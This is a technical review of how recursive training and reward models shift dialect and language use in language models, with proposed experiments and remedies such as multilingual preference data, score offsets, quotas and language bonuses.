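Researchers can make fixed test pairs by applying rules to SAE text or by asking speakers to write them. Multi-VALUE, a widely used rule system, inserts the features of a chosen dialect. Its developers had speakers of several dialects check that the output was grammatical, according to *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025). Rules are cheap and don't change the content. *DialectLLM* (2026) argues that they miss context and often exaggerate features, but also that rewriting by native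 speakers costs too much to do at scale. Rules also fail on some texts, and *EnDive* (2025) found that the failure rate varies by dialect and dataset, so the remaining pairs may not be typical.

Rule-made text may also stay too close to the original. Yang measured an embedding similarity above 0.98 between rule-made dialect texts and their SAE originals, compared with 0.92 between AAL tweets and their human SAE rewrites. The source texts differ, so the rules may not explain the whole difference. De Timmerman and colleagues cite a comparison using the same reasoning problems, in which rule-made AAL lowered models' performance considerably less than versions written by people.

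Evidence conflicts on whether rule-made pairs understate or overstate a dialect gap. Mire and colleagues found that reward models preferred SAE more consistently on rule-made text than on human-written pairs, which suggests that rule-made pairs overstate it. Researchers should therefore measure the size of the gap with speaker-written pairs. Rule-made pairs are useful for checking whether the gap holds across many topics.

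A worse mistake is to use the same feature list to make dialect text and to detect it. Han (2026), in *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery*, trained models on rule-made Korean dialect text and measured how much of the benefit of real dialect data they recovered. The rules could produce every word form on the scoring list. When Han withheld a fifth of the dialect markers from the rules and scored only those, measured recovery of dialect use fell from 91.8% to 8.1%. Comprehension, identification of the region and similarity to human-written dialect did not fall. In a self-training loop, this mistake could make a dialect appear to survive when only the listed words had survived.

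### Recursive training without a reward

Repeatedly training a model on its own text changes the language even when the text isn't scored. Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration in *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*. They fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small language model, on human-written text, had it write a new training set, trained a fresh copy on that set, and continued for six rounds. They did this for news summaries, scientific abstracts and stories. The table shows three of their measures for stories, where higher numbers mean more variety.

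| | Human stories | Round 1 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of three-word sequences that are distinct | 70.6 | 44.2 | 38.6 |
| Average difference in sentence structure | 4.84 | 4.23 | 1.96 |
| Average difference in meaning | 43.7 | 41.4 | 42.5 |

The round 1 model was trained on human stories, so recursion didn't cause the drop from the first column to the second. After that, variety in wording fell modestly, variety in sentence structure fell by more than half, and variety in meaning hardly changed. A study that compared round 6 only with human text would wrongly attribute much of the earlier drop to the loop.

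For stories, Guo and colleagues also tried discarding the fifth of the texts that a grammar classifier rated least acceptable. Diversity then fell faster than in a loop that kept everything, but part of the effect could come from having less text. A loop that discards a fifth at random would settle this. Fresh human text barely slowed the decline when it made up about a fifth of each round's data.

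Liu (2026), in *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language — It Restructures It*, tracked 17 features of English in five models over 11 generations, counting each original model as the first. The models had between 124 million and 2.8 billion parameters. Each produced 3,000 texts per generation and was trained on all of them. Liu sorted the features in advance by how much sentence structure they need, from surface markers such as "however", "perhaps" and dashes up to passives, questions and the subjunctive.

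In GPT-2, the smallest model, connecting words such as "however" more than doubled, while question marks fell by 92% and passives by 56%. Average word length and the depth of sentence diagrams rose, so the writing seemed to be getting richer by the usual summary measures. The next table shows the average change by type of feature for four of the models.

| Model | Surface markers | Local grammar | Clause structure | Subjunctive |
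|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | +25% | −10% | −47% | −53% |
| Pythia-410M | +252% | +79% | +25% | −71% |
| Pythia-1.4B | +200% | +50% | +131% | −44% |
| Pythia-2.8B | +345% | +51% | −3% | +4% |

Surface markers grew in all four, but clause structure clearly declined only in GPT-2. Most of the 131% increase came from a jump in the use of parentheses. The claim that complex syntax disappears is therefore too strong for the larger models, although complex syntax did fare worse than surface markers. Across all five models, the rank correlation between a feature's structural depth and how fast it declined was 0.54.

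Liu also trained GPT-2 on fresh human text for the same number of generations, and the correlation was close to zero. With self-training, the correlation was 0.37, which is not statistically significant for one model. Three shorter runs with other random seeds gave only 0.09 to 0.18. The control therefore weakly supports the idea that self-training causes the pattern.

Neither study tracked a dialect, so the implications for AAL are inferred. Some AAL features are words or spellings, such as "wanna", and others are grammatical, such as habitual *be* or the inverted negative in "can't nobody tell you". If structural features tend to lose ground, a policy could keep AAL vocabulary while its grammar drifted toward SAE. A detector that relies on words would miss this, and speakers would probably find the result fake. This drift could also happen without a reward model, so a developer who saw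 AAL grammar fading could not assume that the reward model caused it.

### An experiment that would separate the views

A limited literature search found no experiment that tracks the share of a dialect or language over several rounds with a real reward model. The closest experiments meet only some of these conditions. Zhang and colleagues ran several rounds with a reward model but measured formatting. Park and colleagues tracked language but rewarded correct answers. Painter and colleagues measured dialect but used a reward that favoured it, and compared stages of training rather than repeated rounds.

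The training loop is routine. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), for example, includes iterated preference tuning with an external reward model as a comparison method, using four responses to each of 5,000 prompts.

A deciding experiment could use a similar loop, with best-of-K selection to keep it simple. The starting policy would have to write both AAL and SAE in reply to the same prompts, which probably means fine-tuning it on replies by AAL speakers first. The prompts should have checkable answers but ask for an explanation in prose, so that every arm can use them. Five arms would start from the same policy:

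- **No filter:** train on all K responses to each prompt.
- **Random filter:** train on one response chosen at random.
- **Reward model:** train on the highest-scoring response.
- **Reward model with the gap removed:** subtract the average SAE advantage from the score of every SAE response, then choose the highest.
- **Correctness check:** train on a random choice among the correct responses.

The size of the adjustment in the fourth arm has to be estimated from pairs that AAL speakers judge equally good, so that the adjustment doesn't remove real differences in quality. The table shows the predicted share of AAL under each view.

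| Arm | Reward models favour SAE | Small preferences compound | No steady preference | Ability matters more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | Background drift only | Background drift only | Background drift only | Background drift only |
| Random filter | Same as no filter | Same as no filter | Same as no filter | Same as no filter |
| Reward model | Falls | Keeps falling, round after round | Rises or falls, depending on the task and reward model | Falls if the policy writes AAL worse |
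| Gap removed | Matches the random filter | Matches the random filter | Much like the plain reward model, since the average gap is small | Still falls |
| Correctness check | Matches the random filter | Matches the random filter | Matches the random filter | Falls if AAL responses are correct less often |

The views in the first two columns are compatible, but the shape of the curve distinguishes them. The odds of AAL against SAE should shrink by a similar factor each round if the preference compounds, and drop once and then level off if it doesn't. Testing the third view requires several reward models and kinds of task, because a single reward model could have a steady preference of its own.

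The result could easily be mixed, in which case the difference between the plain reward model and the version with the gap removed would estimate the effect of the scorer's preference. Any remaining difference between the version with the gap removed and the random filter would come from ability or from something else that affects the score, such as length.

Chance alone moves the share too. If each policy copies its training mix exactly, random selection of $N$ examples per round shifts a share $p$ over $t$ rounds by a typical amount of

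$$\sqrt{\frac{t\,p\,(1-p)}{N}}$$

With 5,000 examples and a share of 30%, random sampling alone would typically shift the share by about two points after ten rounds, so each arm needs several runs with different seeds. Three rounds would be enough to see a preference as strong as the hypothetical half-point gap, which took a dialect from 30% to 12% with four candidates. Background drift emerges more slowly, since the pattern Liu found took about five generations to reach full strength. Computing time is an obstacle. Six rounds of story writing took Guo and colleagues about 700 GPU hours with a 350-million-parameter model, and five arms with three seeds each would mean fifteen runs, preferably with a much larger model.

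## Remedies and what each costs

Developers can act before anyone runs that experiment, but they have to guess which step is causing the loss. Fairer preference data would not have prevented the loss of Ukrainian in a loop that rewarded only correct answers. A bonus for writing in Ukrainian would not help if the reward model scores good and bad Ukrainian answers alike. Remedies exist for the scorer, the selection rule, the reward and the training mix, but researchers have tested most of them for at most one round of training. The main exceptions are language bonuses, which researchers have tested over hundreds of GRPO updates, and outside data, which one team tested over 20 rounds on images.

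### Preference data from more languages

The most direct way to change what a reward model prefers is to change the comparisons it learns from. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) released *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a set of 40,476 human comparisons, 8,063 of them in 13 languages other than English. Chinese makes up 30% of the multilingual part and Indonesian 2%. Three to five people fluent in the language judged each pair, so the multilingual part alone took at least 24,000 judgements.

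The guidelines told annotators to mark down replies in the wrong language, which usually meant any language other than the prompt's. This deliberately makes the data favour replies in the user's language. A reward model trained on such data should penalise a switch to English, though the team didn't test that. An equivalent instruction for dialects would be harder to write, because AAL speakers disagree about whether they want replies in AAL.

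The team trained one reward model on the multilingual part and another on the English parts, both starting from Llama 3.3 70B. They were compared on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, which test whether a model picks the better of two answers. The multilingual model scored higher on RM-Bench (82.4% against 79.9%) and lower on JudgeBench (69.4% against 73.7%). Its advantage on RM-Bench was largely because length affected its judgments less. When the wrong answer was long and the right one short, accuracy fell from 85% to 60% for the English model but only to 78% for the multilingual one. Both tests are in English, so they don't measure whether the multilingual model is better at judging Korean or Polish.

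A conventional reward model trained on all the data scored lower on both tests than either of the two specialised models. The policies differed even more. After training against the English reward model, Llama 3.3 70B rose from 62.4 to 87.0 on Arena Hard, a test of difficult user requests. With the multilingual reward model, it reached only 69.8. The two runs also used different prompts, and a bias toward long answers in the language model that judges Arena Hard may explain part of the gap. A developer who looked only at this score would still reject the multilingual reward model.

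None of this covers dialects. The 13 languages are all widely used, and the data does not even separate simplified from traditional Chinese. AAL speakers could judge pairs in the same way, but someone would have to recruit and pay them.

### Reward models that reason before scoring

Another approach is to have the reward model explain its judgement before it gives a score. In *MR3*, Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025) trained such models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on 100,000 examples in 72 languages. Each model reads the prompt, one or more responses and a rubric that describes what to look for. It then writes its reasoning, a short explanation and a score.

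A much larger open model, GPT-OSS-120B, wrote the reasoning that the smaller models learned to imitate. It judged each example three times:

1. With the instructions and rubric in English, reasoning in English.
2. With both translated into the language of the example, still reasoning in English.
3. With both translated, reasoning in that language too.

The team kept an example only if the large model was right all three times, then discarded those that a smaller version could solve consistently. The first filter allows a fair comparison of reasoning languages. But it also removes every example that the large model gets wrong only when it reasons in a language such as Swahili, which is where a reward model most needs improvement.

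The resulting models outperformed GPT-OSS-120B on multilingual tests of reward models while being up to nine times smaller. In a study covering 12 languages, 20 annotators often preferred the models' reasoning to that of other reward models, even in languages absent from the training data. The models still performed best when prompted in English and reasoning in English. Anugraha and colleagues also used the models' judgements to train a policy with DPO, but did not repeat the process over several rounds.

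Zhang and colleagues, who built the CARB benchmark, propose a related method called Think-as-Locals. The reward model first writes criteria for a good answer in the relevant culture, then uses them to judge the responses. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for picking the right response and for writing good criteria. The researchers report that reward models trained this way react less to an answer's surface features.

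The training needs a known right answer for every example. That is reasonable for the meaning of an idiom, but more doubtful for values, because people in the same country often disagree about them. CARB draws its values questions from the World Values Survey. A reward model trained on a single right answer per culture might learn stereotypes.

CARB may be the cheaper remedy, since a developer can use it to choose a reward model before training anything. In the CARB paper's test, 20 reward models each picked the best of 16 responses to questions about culture. A reward model's rank on CARB was a good guide to how well its picks did, while its rank on M-RewardBench was a poor one.

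Wang and colleagues estimate that a reward model that reasons by writing a critique needs over 100 times as much computation per judgement as one that only outputs a number. In a loop that scores eight responses to each of 20,000 prompts, a reward model that writes 300 tokens per judgement would generate 48 million tokens every round.

Reasoning does not remove language offsets either. Zhou and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B as a judge that reasoned before scoring. Under a single cut-off for safety responses, its acceptance rates still differed by up to 33 percentage points between languages, compared with 20 for GPT-4.1-mini.

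### Subtracting each language's offset

In a loop with a global threshold, the simplest repair is to correct the scores. Zhou and colleagues estimate a language's offset as the difference between its average score $\mu_\ell$ and the average over all languages, and subtract it from every score in that language:

$$s'(x,\ell) = s(x,\ell) - (\mu_\ell - \mu_{\text{all}})$$

This has the same effect as giving each language its own cut-off. The table shows the gap between the languages with the highest and lowest acceptance rates, averaged over four reward models.

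| Type of prompt | Gap before correction | Gap after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 33.8 points | 13.5 points |
| Hard chat | 43.0 points | 13.0 points |
| Reasoning | 20.1 points | 7.5 points |
| Safety | 36.9 points | 12.2 points |

The average reduction was 60.9%. The researchers appear to have estimated the offsets on the same items they then tested, about 100 per language and category, so the correction would probably work less well on new responses. They also report that it removes all variation between the languages' average scores, but subtracting the averages necessarily does that.

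One reason for the remaining gap is that scores are more spread out in some languages than in others. The standard deviation is 5.92 in English and 4.69 in Persian. If scores follow a bell curve, a cut-off five points above the average keeps 20% of English responses and 14% of Persian ones, even after the correction. Dividing each language's scores by their standard deviation would fix this, but no single number per language can fix differences that also depend on the item.

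As with a dialect correction, the offset has to come from texts of equal quality. The experiment used translations, but in a real loop the policy's Ukrainian answers may be worse than its English ones, and subtracting each language's average score would then let more bad Ukrainian into the training data. So the developer needs matched text in every language. The offsets also have to be measured again whenever the reward model changes.

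The correction also depends on knowing what language a text is in. When the researchers wrapped Hindi safety prompts in English, a common language identifier labelled 44% of them as English. The reward model Skywork-LLaMA-8B scores English lower than Hindi, so its cut-off is −22.06 for English and −13.45 for Hindi. Under the English cut-off, 75% of the mixed texts passed instead of the intended 50%. Someone could exploit this error to get harmful text past a safety filter, and ordinary users who mix languages would trigger it by accident.

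For dialects, the developer would have to run a detector on every reply and add points to those in AAL. Replies that the detector mistakes for AAL would also get the points, and a policy might earn them by respelling a few words.

### Ranking within a prompt, and quotas

If all the responses to a prompt are in one language, ranking them against each other makes the offset correction unnecessary. But ranking sets no minimum standard, so it keeps the best response even when all of them are bad. A separate check for correctness or safety would set a minimum, though a learned safety check could bring the language offset back. Ranking also doesn't remove any reward gap that comes from the response rather than the prompt.

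A quota addresses the response-side gap by reserving places for a variety. In the invented example below, the developer keeps four of six responses to one prompt. The reward model subtracts half a point from any response in AAL. "Quality" is the score a fair reward model would give.

| Response | Dialect | Quality | Score | Kept with no quota | Kept if one must be AAL | Kept if two must be AAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
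| A | SAE | 3.0 | 3.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | SAE | 2.6 | 2.6 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C | SAE | 2.2 | 2.2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| D | SAE | 2.1 | 2.1 | Yes | No | No |
| E | AAL | 2.5 | 2.0 | No | Yes | Yes |
| F | AAL | 1.0 | 0.5 | No | No | Yes |

With no quota, the average quality of the kept responses is 2.48. Reserving one place brings in E, which the reward model had wrongly ranked below D, and raises the average to 2.58. Reserving a second place brings in F, which is much worse than the response it displaces, and lowers the average to 2.28. So a quota can correct for a biased scorer up to a point, beyond which it trains the policy on weaker text.

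The developer can't see the quality column, so it is hard to know where that point lies. If the policy writes AAL badly, a strict quota would train it on its own caricature of AAL every round, while the AAL share looked healthy. AAL speakers would have to check samples of the text the quota admits. There is also no obvious size for the quota.

### Rewarding the user's language

If English wins because a policy is more often right in English, a developer can pay the policy to stay in the user's language. Park and colleagues tried two such bonuses on the Ukrainian maths problems in *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language*. The proportion bonus grows with the share of Ukrainian words, called WR here:

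$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{correct}} + \lambda\,\text{WR}$$

They set λ to 0.5. The threshold bonus is instead a flat 0.5, given only if at least half of the words are Ukrainian and the response has more than ten words. The length minimum prevents the policy from getting the bonus for a one-word reply.

Another remedy tested was a filter that discards any response with at least half of its words in English and samples again, which amounts to a quota of 100%. Other runs used less random sampling or mixed in problems in other languages. All the results are for Llama 3.2 3B, which solved 54% of the problems before training.

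| Training method | Accuracy on Ukrainian problems | Ukrainian share of words |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward only | 70.9% | 0.3% |
| With the proportion bonus | 62.5% | 81.6% |
| With the threshold bonus | 62.1% | 85.0% |
| With the filter | 63.8% | 88.0% |
| Lower sampling temperature (0.8) | 65.6% | 81.2% |
| Korean problems added | 72.1% | 0.0% |
| Korean, Chinese and English problems added | 63.5% | 79.6% |

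Every method that kept Ukrainian scored 5 to 9 points lower in accuracy than the run that switched to English, but at least 8 points higher than the untrained model. The paper ranks the language bonus above lowering the sampling temperature, but on these figures the lower temperature gave higher accuracy with about the same share of Ukrainian. Each method was run only once, so I wouldn't trust either ranking.

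The bonus needed depends on the gap in ability between the languages. Suppose a policy answers 80% of problems correctly in English and 50% in Ukrainian. Under the proportion bonus, an all-Ukrainian response earns an average reward of 0.5 + λ and an English one earns 0.8, so Ukrainian earns more only if λ is above 0.3. On harder problems with a wider gap, the same bonus could be too small. The bonus also rewards wrong answers, as long as they are in Ukrainian.

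Dobler and colleagues avoided that by giving the language bonus only to correct answers. In the same hypothetical case, a Ukrainian response would receive an average reward of 0.5 × (1 + λ), so λ would have to be above 0.6 for Ukrainian to have the higher average. This version protects accuracy better but does less to protect the language.

The bonus still worked well in experiments. Over 500 training steps, models rewarded for reasoning in the prompt's language did so in 94.9% of responses in languages they had trained on. Models rewarded for reasoning in English were more accurate, by an average of 1.3 to 4.1 points depending on the model. The advantage was larger in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than in French, German, Chinese or Japanese, so speakers of languages with less training data give up more accuracy to get reasoning they can read.

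The bonus can only reinforce a language that already appears in the samples. The researchers used it only where at least 2.5% of a model's first responses reasoned in the target language. At that rate, only about 18% of groups of eight responses would contain at least one that did. For most of the Qwen3 models that had already been through their developer's later training, Chinese was the only language besides English to qualify. Restoring a language that has nearly disappeared from a model's samples would have to start with supervised fine-tuning.

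As a side effect, models trained with this bonus in one language and prompted in another reasoned in the training language 51% of the time and in the prompt's language 35% of the time. Training on 11 languages together solved this, and the models then reasoned in the prompt's language even when they had not trained on it.

This remedy has the best evidence over repeated updates of any for a loop that drifts toward English. But that evidence comes from reasoning problems with checkable answers, and counting words by alphabet can't separate AAL from SAE because both use the same alphabet.

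### Rewarding dialect features

*DiaLLM* shows what can happen when the bonus is for a dialect. Painter and colleagues built a classifier that looks for features of non-standard English listed in eWAVE, an atlas of grammatical variation in Englishes around the world. They used 20 features for Australian English, 30 for Northern British English and 38 for Indian English. If the classifier gives feature $i$ a probability $q_i$ of appearing in a reply $y$, the dialect part of the reward is

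$$\varphi_{\text{dial}}(y) = \log\Big(1 + \sum_i q_i\Big)$$

The full reward adds two measures of whether the reply keeps the meaning of a reference answer $\hat{y}$. One is COMET, a translation-quality score, and the other is the similarity of the two texts' embeddings:

$$R = 0.8\,\varphi_{\text{dial}}(y) + 0.1\,\varphi_{\text{COMET}}(y,\hat{y}) + 0.1\,\varphi_{\cos}(y,\hat{y})$$

The researchers first put all three parts on a common scale. Because of the logarithm, each extra feature adds less to the score than the last, but always adds something. A reply with two clear features gets a dialect score of 1.10 before rescaling, and one with ten gets 2.40. The formula doesn't account for whether a speaker would use those features together, or would use them in that sentence at all.

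That probably explains why people and a judge model rated the GRPO replies the least dialectal. One Qwen reply in the Northern British style, for example, mentions decisions that "align with me core values".

The earlier training stages improved the models' writing more than GRPO did. The team first continued pretraining on about 20 million tokens from the International Corpus of English, which covers 18 varieties, and then fine-tuned on replies converted into the target dialect using rules. Annotators judged the fine-tuned Llama model more dialectal than an ordinary instruction-tuned one in 84% of decided comparisons for Indian English, 87% for Northern British English, and 48% for Australian English, which is no better than chance. Adding GRPO to the fine-tuned model brought no clear improvement in any of the three dialects.

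Painter and colleagues call their main finding a gap between robustness and generation, meaning between understanding a dialect and writing it. Scores on tests of understanding barely changed in the last stage of training. The fine-tuned Qwen model scored 89.8% on judging sentiment in Indian English, and between 89.6% and 90.0% after each of three further training methods, even though those methods visibly changed how it wrote. A developer who tracks only comprehension would therefore miss most of what a dialect reward does.

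The process had other drawbacks. Continued pretraining lowered Qwen's score on a set of hard reasoning tasks from 70.0% to 55.9%, although some later training raised it above its original level. When the team used DPO to make Qwen write Australian English, its accuracy on language tests rewritten in AAL fell from 55.9% to 50.0%, so training a model on one dialect can make it worse at another. Each variety also needs its own model and a way to tell which users want it. The team ran the stages once, without feeding the results back into another round.

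### Choosing how much outside text to add

A developer who wants to limit drift with reference data has to decide how much to buy. Wei and colleagues offer a method for finding the cheapest mix that keeps chosen types of output above a minimum share.

The developer sets a minimum share θ for each protected type and a price for one example of every type. The method then assumes the worst, which is that the policy's own output, again a share η of each round's data, contains none of the protected type. In the simplest case, where each output belongs to exactly one type, the reference data must satisfy

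$$p_{\text{ref}}(\text{protected type}) \ge \frac{\theta}{1-\eta}$$

Suppose a developer wants at least 10% of the output to be in a dialect and trains on 5,000 examples per round. If half of those examples are reference data, 20% of the reference data must be in the dialect. If only a fifth are, 50% must be. Either way, the developer needs 500 dialect texts per round and can save money only on the other reference data. The algorithm tries different values of η and finds the cheapest mix for each.

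The researchers tested it in their 20-round image experiment, again with users who initially wanted only planes. They aimed to keep frogs, horses, ships and trucks at at least 8% each, with example prices of 25 to 30 for those classes and 1 for planes and cars.

| Reference data | Share of training mix | Cost per round | Shares of the four protected classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal amounts of all ten classes | 50% | 41,000 | 5.9% to 7.7% |
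| Equal amounts of all ten classes | 80% | 65,600 | 9.7% to 11.3% |
| Mix chosen by the algorithm | 33% | 44,043 | 8.4% to 11.3% |

The chosen mix cost a third less than the equal mix that also met the target. However, the cheapest mix never needs more than one type of text beyond the number of protected features, so an unprotected language variety would get almost no outside text and could disappear faster than under an equal mix. The mathematical guarantee also requires far more reference data than the 33% used here, so the evidence that this mix works is a single run of the experiment.

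### Finding the text

The method assumes a known price per example, but for many dialects there may be no suitable data to buy. Painter and colleagues chose the International Corpus of English because they found no comparable collection covering so many varieties. They requested data for more than the 18 varieties they used, but some of the teams holding the data never replied, and other data was not in a usable digital form. The corpus is also mostly formal or semi-formal, with material such as legal proceedings and scripted broadcasts, so it is a poor guide to how people write casual messages to family.

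Permission from the holder of a corpus does not imply consent from the people in it. Speakers who let linguists study their recordings have not necessarily agreed to let a company train a chatbot to imitate their speech. Social media posts are easier to collect, but their writers were not asked either. Mire and colleagues' worries about appropriation and surveillance apply especially to these posts.

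Commissioning new writing avoids much of this. A developer could pay AAL speakers to answer the prompts used in the loop, tell them what the text is for, and let them decide how much AAL to use in each reply. At 15 minutes a reply, the 500 texts in the example would take 125 hours. Reusing them in every round would keep the cost down, but the policy might then memorize those replies instead of learning to write the dialect.
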